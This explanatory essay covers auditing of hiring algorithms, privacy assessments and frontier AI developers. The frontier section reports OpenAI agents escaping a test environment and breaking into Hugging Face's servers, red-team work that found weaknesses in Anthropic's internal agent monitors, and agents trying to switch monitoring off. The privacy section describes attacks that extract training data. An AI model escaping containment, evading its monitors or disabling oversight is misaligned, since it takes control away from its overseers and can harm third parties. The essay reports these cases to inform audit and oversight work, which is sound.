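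An accurate audit is useful only if someone then reduces the bias it finds, and a less biased system may still harm the people it judges. The New York audits have found some low impact ratios, but there is no good evidence that they have reduced bias in hiring.

It is hard to tell whether published audits reduce bias, partly because the tools are hard to follow over time. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports they identified from 2023. Some employers or auditors had posted the new report at the same web address, overwriting the old one. Some later audits seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier ones. Without a version number, a reader can't tell whether a better ratio came from a better tool, different applicants or a different choice of records.

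The law may have had some effect by discouraging employers from using the tools. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. This removes any bias the tools had there, but the recruiters who replaced them may be more or less biased, and no law requires the employer to measure that. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) discusses a state comptroller's review that criticised the city's enforcement, so other employers may have felt little pressure to change.

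The best evidence that a published audit can reduce bias comes from face analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well three companies' software classified people as men or women, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from six countries. The software misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men but between a fifth and a third of darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the results to the companies, then published them with the companies' names.

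Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the original audit had not covered. Their paper, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), gives these error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | Original audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

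All three companies that the first audit had named improved greatly, and all three did better in the second test than Amazon and Kairos, which it hadn't named. This suggests that publicity made a difference but doesn't prove it, because nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos had performed earlier, and the researchers didn't choose at random which companies to name. The three companies may also have tuned their software to photographs like those in the test, so the improvement could be smaller on other photographs.

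The follow-up also didn't measure harm. More accurate software might spare some people from errors, but it could make them easier to monitor. Unlike in New York's system, outsiders chose the products, ran the same test on all of them, and later repeated it, and companies couldn't hide a bad result by declining to post it.

In Amsterdam, by contrast, tests led the city to abandon a system, as MIT Technology Review, the investigative group Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported in June 2025. The city had developed a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that caseworkers should investigate for errors or fraud. Its designers deliberately left out characteristics such as sex and nationality, but in tests the model still wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others.

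The developers changed the weights of cases in the training data, which reduced the gap in tests. The city then tried the model on real applications, and the model was biased again, this time against women and Dutch nationals. The pilot also failed to deliver the improvement over caseworkers the city had hoped for. Officials ended the project in late 2023.

The pilot is better evidence that auditing can prevent harm than either New York or *Gender Shades*, because the model never went into regular use. But the city went back to caseworkers, who may also be biased, so whether applicants benefited depends on how the caseworkers compare with the model. The pilot also shows why passing a bias test before launch isn't enough. When a vendor retests a retrained tool, it should check all groups, not just the one that did badly the first time.

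Amsterdam could act on its results more easily than most companies. It had paid for the model but wasn't trying to sell it, and its officials had to answer to voters. The hiring vendor would lose revenue by withdrawing its tool, and New York's law gives it no reason to.

### How auditors may obtain sensitive data

Amsterdam could not have run its tests without data on applicants' backgrounds. Many companies avoid collecting such data because they consider it risky. One auditor told Groves and colleagues about clients who had no records of ethnicity or sex and wrongly concluded that their tools couldn't be biased. Removing this information from a tool does little to prevent bias, because other details in a CV, such as a women's college or a career gap, can stand in for it.

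In New York, the simplest lawful way to collect demographic data is to ask applicants, make the question optional, and store the answers where neither the recruiters nor the tool can see them. Many people won't answer, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection doesn't let auditors infer the missing data from names or with software. The ban is sensible for the official figures because such guesses are often wrong about individuals, but it also prevents auditors from using a careful estimate to narrow the range of possible ratios in the audit.

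In Milan, the rules depend on the characteristic. EU data protection law treats sex and age as ordinary personal data, so the employer needs a lawful basis for processing them and must tell applicants what it does with the data. Ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation are special categories, which companies may process only under a listed exception. Explicit consent is one exception, but it is a weak basis in recruitment because applicants may fear that refusing will count against them.

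The AI Act also permits the use of special-category data to detect and correct bias. The 2024 version gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems, but the 2026 amendments extended it to deployers and to other kinds of AI system. The employer in Milan can therefore test how the tool treats its own applicants instead of depending on the vendor's figures from other clients. It has to meet the same conditions as the vendor, including limiting who can see the data and recording why it needed them. The permission doesn't oblige applicants to answer, so missing data remain a problem.

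Read strictly, the ban on letting other parties access the data would stop the company from giving applicants' ethnicity to an independent auditor. The auditor can instead write the analysis program herself, watch the company run it on its own computers, and leave with only the counts for each group. She should first test the program on made-up records with a known answer. She should also withhold very small counts, because a table showing that the tool rejected the only Roma applicant would reveal who that was.

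An auditor can also test the tool with fictitious CVs, which requires no data on real people. Economists have long tested employers this way. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 fictitious CVs, giving each a name common among either white or Black Americans. CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. An auditor could submit 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the name and compare the tool's scores. If the scores differ systematically, the names must be the cause, which a comparison of real applicants cannot establish as clearly. But the method would not detect a penalty for career gaps, because both CVs in each pair would have the same gap.

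## Auditing for privacy, and whether assessments prevent violations

An auditor can test the hiring tool with fictitious CVs, without using data on real people, but the vendor trained the tool on thousands of real applications. A privacy auditor has to find out whether the vendor was entitled to use them, who else receives them, and whether an outsider could extract them from the trained model.

### The record of processing and the impact assessment

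The auditor should start with the record of processing, an inventory required by Article 30 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). For each use of personal data, the record lists the purpose, the kinds of people and data involved, the recipients, any transfers outside the EU and, where possible, the deletion date. If an activity is missing from the record, every later check has probably missed it too. Some organisations with fewer than 250 staff are exempt. In 2025 the European Commission proposed raising that limit to 750, except for processing likely to put people at high risk, so a hiring tool would probably still need an entry.

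Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any high-risk processing starts. One trigger is extensive profiling that leads to decisions that seriously affect people, which includes ranking job applicants. In the assessment, the organisation must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and set out measures against them. If the Milan employer plans to send the tool photographs and dates of birth that the ranking doesn't use, it should discover this when it judges necessity.

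The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The employer is the controller for its own applicants, and the vendor is the controller for the old applications it trained on, so each needs its own assessment. A controller that still sees a high risk after taking measures to reduce it must consult the data protection authority before starting. But the controller rates the risk itself, so it can avoid the consultation by rating the risk as medium. It doesn't have to publish the assessment.

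### When a trained model counts as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so vendors have a reason to claim that their trained models contain no personal data. Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, when such a claim holds. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) requires that the chance of extracting a person's training data from the model, or of obtaining them through its answers, even by accident, be insignificant. This must hold for every person in the data, against all means that someone is reasonably likely to use. A model that anyone can download therefore needs stronger evidence than one that only employees can access.

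The Board would ideally like authorities to find the following in the developer's files:

- the impact assessment, or the reasons for not doing one, and any advice from the data protection officer
- the measures taken for each source of training data, with web addresses where relevant
- the measures taken over the model's life to keep personal data out or check that they are absent
- reports on attack tests, stating who ran them, when, how and with what results
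- the amount of training data relative to the number of parameters, since a large model with little data has more room to memorise
- what the developer told customers and the public about the remaining risks

Complete documentation doesn't prove that an AI model is anonymous. But if an authority can't confirm from the documentation that the developer took effective measures, it may find a breach of the GDPR's accountability duty, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model. The Board's opinion doesn't cover how to do an impact assessment, as Mondaq notes, so developers will have to look elsewhere for guidance.

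Under the opinion, if the vendor trained its tool unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, authorities should also consider whether the employer properly checked the data's origin before using the tool. If the vendor can show that it anonymized the model after the unlawful training, the GDPR no longer applies to running the model. The vendor could then keep benefiting from data it should never have used, though authorities can still punish it for the original training.

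### California and China

California's new privacy regulations and their duty to assess risks took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *CCPA 2025 updated regulations* (2025). The duty covers selling personal data, processing sensitive data and using automated tools for significant decisions such as hiring. Businesses that use automated tools for such decisions face further requirements from January 2027. Privacy World (2025) calls the final rules far less burdensome than the original proposal.

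A business whose data processing presents a "significant risk" to consumers' security must also complete a cybersecurity audit and certify to the state that it has done so, Morrison Foerster (2025) explains. The first deadline is 1 April 2028, for businesses that make over $100 million, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). Smaller businesses have deadlines in 2029 and 2030. These audits cover break-ins and leaks, so a business could pass one while deliberately sharing its customers' data with a partner.

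China requires audits of privacy compliance as a whole. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Administration of Compliance Audits of Personal Information Protection* (2025) took effect on 1 May 2025. Companies that handle the data of more than 10 million people must audit themselves or hire an auditor at least every two years. Others choose a reasonable interval, or audit yearly if they process minors' data, according to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog. The authorities can order a company to hire an outside auditor when they see serious risks, according to CMS's *China issues new measures on personal information protection compliance audits*. An outside firm may not audit the same company more than three times in a row.

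| Document | Who does the work | What the regulator receives | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU impact assessment | The controller | Nothing, unless it asks or a high risk remains | Since May 2018 |
| California risk assessment | The business | A yearly summary; the full assessment on request | Duty since 1 January 2026; first summaries due 1 April 2028 |
| California cybersecurity audit | An independent auditor, from inside or outside the business | A certification that the business completed the audit | First certifications due 2028 to 2030, depending on revenue |
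| China, periodic audit | The company or an outside firm | Usually nothing | Since 1 May 2025 |
| China, ordered audit | An outside firm | The audit report | Since 1 May 2025 |

### Testing whether a model repeats its training records

An auditor can test whether a model has memorised someone's CV, which she can't determine from documents. She takes a sample of training records and a matching sample that the vendor held back from training. She gives the model the beginning of each record and counts how often it reproduces the rest word for word. The results for the held-back records show how often the model can do this by guessing common phrases.

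The vendor can make the test more precise by adding invented records to the training data, a method that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2019. If an invented CV contains a random six-digit number, and the trained model rates that number as more likely than any of the other 999,999, the model has almost certainly memorised the record.

A model can memorise training data without revealing it in ordinary use. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. After a while it began printing passages from its training data instead, some with real people's contact details. The researchers extracted more than 10,000 passages for about $200.

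In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, whose parameters Meta has published, had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce short passages at least half the time. It had memorised far less of most other books. The result can't be carried over to hiring, because a famous book appears on the web in many copies, while a CV may appear in the training data only once. An applicant who sent the same CV to forty of the vendor's clients would be at greater risk, and the vendor should remove such duplicates before training.

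The hiring tool returns only a score, so a recruiter can't use it to retrieve the text of a CV. If the vendor built it by fine-tuning a language model on old applications, someone who obtained the model itself could still try to extract text from those applications.

### Testing whether an attacker can identify whose data the model used

An attacker may learn something private without recovering any of the training text. If the vendor trained its tool on applications to one employer, anyone who can show that a person's CV was in the data learns that she applied there, which she may want to keep from her current employer. In a membership test, the attacker scores each record and guesses that the model was trained on those whose scores pass a threshold, as *Win-k* (2025) explains. The simplest score measures how well the model predicts the record's text, since models usually predict text they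 were trained on better than new text. Stronger attacks compare this score with the score from a similar model that was not trained on the record.

Suppose an auditor runs such an attack on 10,000 CVs that the vendor used for training ("members") and 10,000 that it held back. The attack flags 200 members, or 2%, and 10 non-members, a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Random guessing with the same false-alarm rate would flag only 10 members, so the attack finds 20 times as many. Yet its overall accuracy is only 51%, because it correctly classifies 200 members and 9,990 non-members out of 20,000 CVs. A vendor that reported only the 51% could make the attack look little better than random guessing, although 200 of the 210 CVs it flagged were in the training data.

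The AUC, a common summary figure, has the same problem. It is the chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. If this attack guesses about everyone except those it flags, its AUC is about 0.51. An auditor should therefore report how many members the attack finds at a low false-alarm rate.

How much an attacker learns also depends on whom he tests. If he tests a million people, of whom only the same 10,000 were in the data, he flags 200 people correctly and 990 wrongly, so only 17% of the people he flags were in the data.

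Recent attacks do somewhat better than the one in the example. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) tested its method on models trained further on a particular collection of texts. The method's average AUC over six collections was 0.826. On educational texts, it found 2.6% of members at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.7% for the next best method. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) presents a simpler method, which found 12.4% of members at a false-alarm rate of 1% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained further on medical notes. At lower false-alarm rates, it often did worse than newer methods.

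These results don't directly measure the risk to job applicants. Much of the text was synthetic, and the attacks use the probabilities a model assigns to each word, which a hiring tool doesn't have to reveal. The results also concern further training on small collections of text. Michael Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that most attacks barely beat chance on the huge collections used in language models' initial training.

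The comparison group is easy to get wrong. If the members are last year's CVs and the non-members are this year's, an attack can succeed by distinguishing the dates. Jie Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that most membership tests can't prove that a model used someone's data, because the tester has no sound way to measure false alarms. The vendor can avoid the problem by choosing at random, before training, which records to hold back.

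A clean result also becomes outdated quickly. The EDPB warns that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. When a new method finds nearly four times as many members of the training data as the previous best, an unchanged model that passed last month may fail today.

Differential privacy offers a guarantee that also covers future attacks. The developer limits each record's influence during training and adds random noise. The number ε measures how much one record can still affect the model, and the share of members that any attack finds can't exceed about e^ε times its false-alarm rate. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the limit is 0.27% for ε = 1 and 2% for ε = 3. For ε = 8 the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit at that rate. An auditor can also use the formula to test a developer's claim. If her attack finds 2% of members at a 0.1%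 false-alarm rate, a claim that ε = 1 is almost certainly false. However, more noise usually makes the model less accurate.

### Facebook's assessments in the Cambridge Analytica period

None of these tests would reveal data that a company deliberately shares with others. The best-known failure of privacy assessment involved such sharing, though not an AI model. In 2012 Facebook settled US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had misled users about privacy. The settlement required an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, the Daily Herald reported.

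At the time, Facebook apps could also collect data about their users' friends. The developer of a personality quiz used this to gather data on up to 87 million people and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. EPIC dates the collection to 2014–2016. PwC's assessment covering February 2015 to February 2017 nevertheless concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to documents EPIC (2018) obtained. Facebook had known of the misuse since 2015, but 9to5Mac reported that it was unclear whether the company had told PwC.

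The problem went beyond one app. Facebook had promised to start cutting off developers' access to friends' data in 2014, but the Department of Justice later alleged that some developers kept it until June 2018, which would include the whole two-year period PwC assessed. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle that case, without admitting the allegations.

### Why the assessors missed it

PwC's conclusion may have been correct by the standard it used. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that in such assessments the company being assessed sets that standard. *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) examined the public versions of the Facebook assessments and of similar ones for Google. The Google assessors checked seven points, including whether Google had a written privacy programme and employees working on it. They based their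 opinion on "management assertions", the company's own statements about its controls. Such a review will rarely find a problem that managers have overlooked, and Gray notes that most FTC privacy cases start with such a problem.

The testing could be equally shallow. An assessor may conclude that a company has a strong password policy by reading it, without trying to create a weak password. Google's assessors counted interviewing staff as testing a control.

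The most damaging omission was probably the lack of data-flow maps, which show what data a company collects, where it goes and who can access it. Gray found no sign of such maps in the public versions. Without one, an assessor can confirm that a contract forbids developers to resell data, but can't see which developers have the data or what they did with it. The public version of Google's first assessment also didn't mention the FTC's investigation of how Google tracked users of Apple's Safari browser, though that investigation was under way during the period the assessment covered.

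Gray had worked at the FTC and later joined DuckDuckGo, a competitor of Google. Much of the text was redacted, so some of the missing work may be in the redacted parts, but the seven points and the reliance on management are visible in the rest.

A weak assessment can also protect the company. In 2015 FTC commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented from a case against the identity-protection firm LifeLock, arguing that the agency should not fault data security that an outside assessor had approved.

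### A stricter order for the same company

The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) addressed most of these faults. The assessor may not base any finding primarily on management's assertions, and must list the evidence used and explain why it is enough. The FTC approves the assessor and can demand the assessor's documents. Facebook must also tell the assessor and the FTC when an outside company has misused the data of 500 or more users, a requirement that would have covered Cambridge Analytica.

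The new assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, reviewed the period from October 2020 to April 2021. It found that the foundations of an effective programme were in place but "substantial additional work" was necessary. The FTC's 2023 *Order to Show Cause* lists the handling of outside developers among the problem areas, though the public version hides nearly all the details. The FTC proposed to stop the company, by then called Meta, from launching new products until an assessor confirmed that no material gaps remained.

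In *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023), Meta replied that it had worked intensively on the assessor's findings and had itself found and fixed the coding errors the FTC complained of. MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt* (2026) reports that in April the government asked a federal court to let the FTC reopen the order. In a separate case, a New Mexico judge has ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for false public statements about privacy, some made after the scandal, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*.

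The contrast between PwC and Protiviti, like the Gujarat pollution experiment, suggests that better rules produce more critical reports. It is weaker evidence than the experiment, because Protiviti reviewed a new and larger programme in its first six months, when gaps were to be expected. It also doesn't show that users' data became safer. California has adopted a similar rule that bars its cybersecurity audits from relying primarily on management's assertions. The state's privacy agency also has its own audit unit, which is considering using test accounts, according to IAPP.

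### Websites with a privacy seal

Certification can also fail by attracting the wrong applicants. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared about half a million popular websites in 2006, using automated tests by the security firm SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor signed up at each site with a different email address to see which sites led to junk mail, and installed the programs that sites offered to see whether they contained spyware.

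| Seal | Sites tested | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| BBBOnLine Privacy | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |

Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The gap remained after he allowed for popularity and looked only at sites with downloads or email forms. Dishonest sites have the most to gain from looking honest, and TRUSTe relied heavily on applicants' descriptions of themselves, so the gap could exist even if the seal made no site worse. TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints since 2003 required a member to change anything.

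BBBOnLine checked applicants more thoroughly, and the sites it certified did better. But it certified only 287 sites, and if the seal had no relation to whether a site was bad, a group that small would still contain three or fewer bad sites by chance about 7% of the time. The scheme also grew slowly and then closed to new applicants.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of Edelman's study, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims could be true and the certified sites could still be worse than average. Edelman's measure is more open to criticism, because spam and spyware are not the same as breaking a privacy policy, and Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But in 2014 TRUSTe settled FTC charges that it had skipped its promised yearly check more than 1,000 times. The study did not involve AI, but an AI product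 seal that relied on vendors' own descriptions would attract the same kind of applicant.

### Whether impact assessments change anything

Researchers know little about the effect of impact assessments. Leonardo Iwaya and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of how organisations use them, and reported in 2024 that evidence of the assessments' effectiveness was scarce and sometimes contradictory. A good assessment may prevent a violation that nobody hears about, so counting scandals understates the benefit. Measuring the benefit would require comparing similar projects with and without assessments, which is difficult because the law requires an assessment for every high-risk project.

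A completed assessment of an AI system can still be inadequate. South Wales Police completed one and went ahead with using cameras that matched faces in public places against a watchlist. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the assessment did not properly address the risks to people's rights, because the police had wrongly assumed that their use of the cameras respected the right to privacy.

Some reviews did change products. Gray notes that the Irish data protection authority required 45 changes at Facebook after audits in 2011 and 2012. In 2018 the Dutch justice ministry commissioned an impact assessment of Microsoft Office, which is not an AI system. The assessors recorded what the software sent to Microsoft and found 23,000 to 25,000 types of event, with almost no documentation. Microsoft then published explanations, added settings to limit the data and changed its contract. A second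 assessment in 2019 found that the ministry could use the desktop version without high risks if it applied those settings.

In December 2024 SURF, the Dutch universities' IT cooperative, advised its members not to use Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, after an assessment found four high risks. Microsoft made changes, and in 2025 SURF relaxed its advice, urging members to be cautious with Copilot rather than avoid it.

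In both Dutch cases, the customer commissioned the assessment and could refuse to buy. A single employer in Milan has less bargaining power than a government, but it can use the same method. Its auditor could submit twenty invented applications, each with its own email address, and list every company that the vendor says will receive them. If a recruiter or advertiser not on that list writes to one of the addresses, the auditor will have found a leak that a privacy policy would not have revealed. Receiving no such messages would prove less, because many companies that receive data never contact the people concerned.

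## Auditing the developer of a frontier model

An audit of a frontier developer has to cover the company as well as its products, because a new model may spend months in-house before release. During that time, staff use the model to write code and run experiments, thieves may try to copy it, and managers decide when to release it. An auditor can test a hiring tool that is on sale by sending it invented applications, but she can't test the next version of the language model underneath it this way until that version is released.

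### Why the audit covers the whole company

A model can do damage before it has any customers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from the company's testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. METR, the non-profit that investigated the break-in, had argued since January 2025 that testing a model just before release is not enough, according to the list of posts on its *Updates* page. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot on the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

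An auditor with inside access can also run security tests that no customer could. In March 2026, a METR employee finished three weeks of trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR reported similar results at OpenAI.

Release decisions are harder to test because the only evidence of them is emails, minutes and people's memories. An auditor would want to know who saw the safety results and when, and whether the launch date was already fixed by then.

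Brundage and colleagues argue that risk comes from how a company's software, hardware and governance interact, so an auditor who checks only one can draw the wrong conclusion about the rest. They want audits to cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Illinois, the first US state to require audits of frontier developers, chose a narrower scope.

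### What Illinois requires

Section 10(d) of Illinois Public Act 104-0538 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year, from 1 January 2028, to audit their compliance with section 10. A company that first qualifies as large after that date has 90 days to comply.

Section 10 requires the company to publish and follow a safety framework, issue transparency reports, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased models from theft, how it reviews risks before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it handles models that evade oversight. The audit therefore covers much of what happens before release. But the duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours is in section 15, so the auditor doesn't have to check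 whether the company met it.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could probably qualify by bringing in such experts. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result.

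The developer must provide all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the law. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions make sense for model weights, but if the developer applied them to ordinary records, the auditor would have little evidence to show anyone who later questioned her conclusion. California, by contrast, will require auditors under its own scheme to keep supporting documents for ten years.

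The report must contain seven things:

| Required content | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10 | Whether "substantially" hides any failures |
| Material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations | Whether the same deviation appears again next year |
| A detailed assessment of internal controls, including the power of senior staff | Whether the auditor tested the controls or only read about them |
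| The names of the people who worked on the audit | Whether they have the right expertise |
| How the auditor manages conflicts of interest, and any that its staff have | Shares in the developer, past jobs there, family ties |
| The method and the nature of the information reviewed | What kinds of records are missing from the list |
| The lead auditor's signature | Who is answerable for the conclusion |

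Once the developer has the report, it has 30 days to post a redacted copy on its website, along with a high-level summary, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must keep the full version for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years.

### What the Illinois clause leaves open

The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are an established set of rules for auditing financial statements, but frontier AI has no equivalent. An auditor can borrow the accountants' rules on evidence, but she has to decide for herself how to check a claim that a model couldn't help someone build a weapon.

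The developer also largely sets its own criteria. The law lists ten subjects that a safety framework must address but sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. A company that promises little and keeps its promises could therefore get a cleaner report than one that promises a lot and misses a deadline.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year, so the usual conflict of interest remains despite the ban on payment by results. The auditor does not need approval from the state government.

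The law also does not give the state a clear right to read the whole report. Under subsection (d), the attorney general and the agency receive a redacted copy and can ask for access to the report "with redactions". Subsection (g) lets the developer remove whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Section 15(f) exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public records requests. The legislators evidently expected that the state might sometimes have one, perhaps because a developer volunteered it or the attorney general obtained it in a lawsuit, but these provisions do not require a developer to provide it.

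This limit is odd, because the state already receives confidential summaries of risks from internal use and must restrict access to officials with a specific need to know. Those officials could read the audit report under the same rules.

The requirements to have a framework and to hire an auditor take effect on the same day, so an auditor who started work in January 2028 would have almost no record to examine. The law sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A developer that never hires an auditor faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations.

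### Four levels of assurance

Two audits that both satisfy Illinois could differ greatly in how much they prove. Brundage and colleagues propose labelling audits with four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, so that readers can tell them apart:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice; the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
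| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, checked across the company's systems and processes | More than AAL-2, but deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to expose serious deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

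Suppose a developer claims that no employee used a new model before its safety tests were complete. An auditor at the lowest level might read the policy and ask the head of safety. At the next level, she could interview engineers separately and compare the test dates with the records of who used the model. To rule out deception, she would also have to establish that those records are complete and that no copy of the model was running on undisclosed computers. Ruling out an undisclosed copy is much harder than checking the records the developer provides, because its data centres are enormous.

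Brundage and colleagues recommend funding research and pilot audits to make the top two levels possible. Until then, even a good audit relies on the company being honest about some things, and the audit report should state which.

### When an audit conclusion expires

Frontier models change too fast for yearly audits to keep up. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose adding reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of things that can change quickly, such as how a model responds to customers' software.

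The Illinois law requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, but not a new audit. Last year's audit report could therefore still appear current on the company's website, even though the auditor never examined the company's newer model.

The release date is also the wrong trigger for a new audit of internal risks, because employees can get a more capable model months before the public hears of it. If an auditor finds that a company's monitoring catches agents that try to switch it off, her finding applies to the agents she tested and needs checking again when employees get a more capable model. The report should name the models it covers and lapse on the day most employees can use a new one. The developer would have to tell the auditor that date, and ideally the public too.

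### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If models help to build their successors, a developer may improve them faster than anyone can test them. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how quickly models were improving inside the company to find out to what extent this was happening.

METR's assessment of Anthropic lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews. It took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what else it received, which includes measurements from several stages of training, the computing power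 used in each area, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

Anthropic could decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received the unreleased models to test for itself. METR's access looks closer to assurance level AAL-2 than AAL-1, but it studied one question rather than the company's risks as a whole.

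Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, where someone can state the problem clearly and grade the answer. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines the results of many tests.

| Estimate | Current rate compared with the earlier rate |
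|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same analysis under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval is too narrow for most purposes, because it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumptions about how difficult the test questions are can bring the estimate down to 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

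METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated these estimates as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of two days may still wait a week for the result.

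Outsiders with access only to released models could not have done this work as well. Mowshowitz points out that they could have explained the data as a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. The unreleased models' scores made that explanation much less plausible.

### The August risk report

METR also compared its findings with what Anthropic had told the public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers dangers from its own models, including the risk that they speed up AI research. In the public version, Anthropic put the speedup at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

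Brinsa reports that METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that it would have been more informative to describe the figure as roughly two. The published wording may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader would probably have taken it to mean that the company was well below the threshold.

The threshold mattered because Anthropic had set it in its own safety policy. The company reaches it when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's results as showing that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

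METR's formal conclusion, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was more cautious. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months after that date. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. METR's review may have influenced the decision, but the company had already warned investors that it might soon reach the threshold.

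METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same danger. METR criticized a staff survey for having too few respondents and questions that were not precise enough.

### What Anthropic redacted, and why

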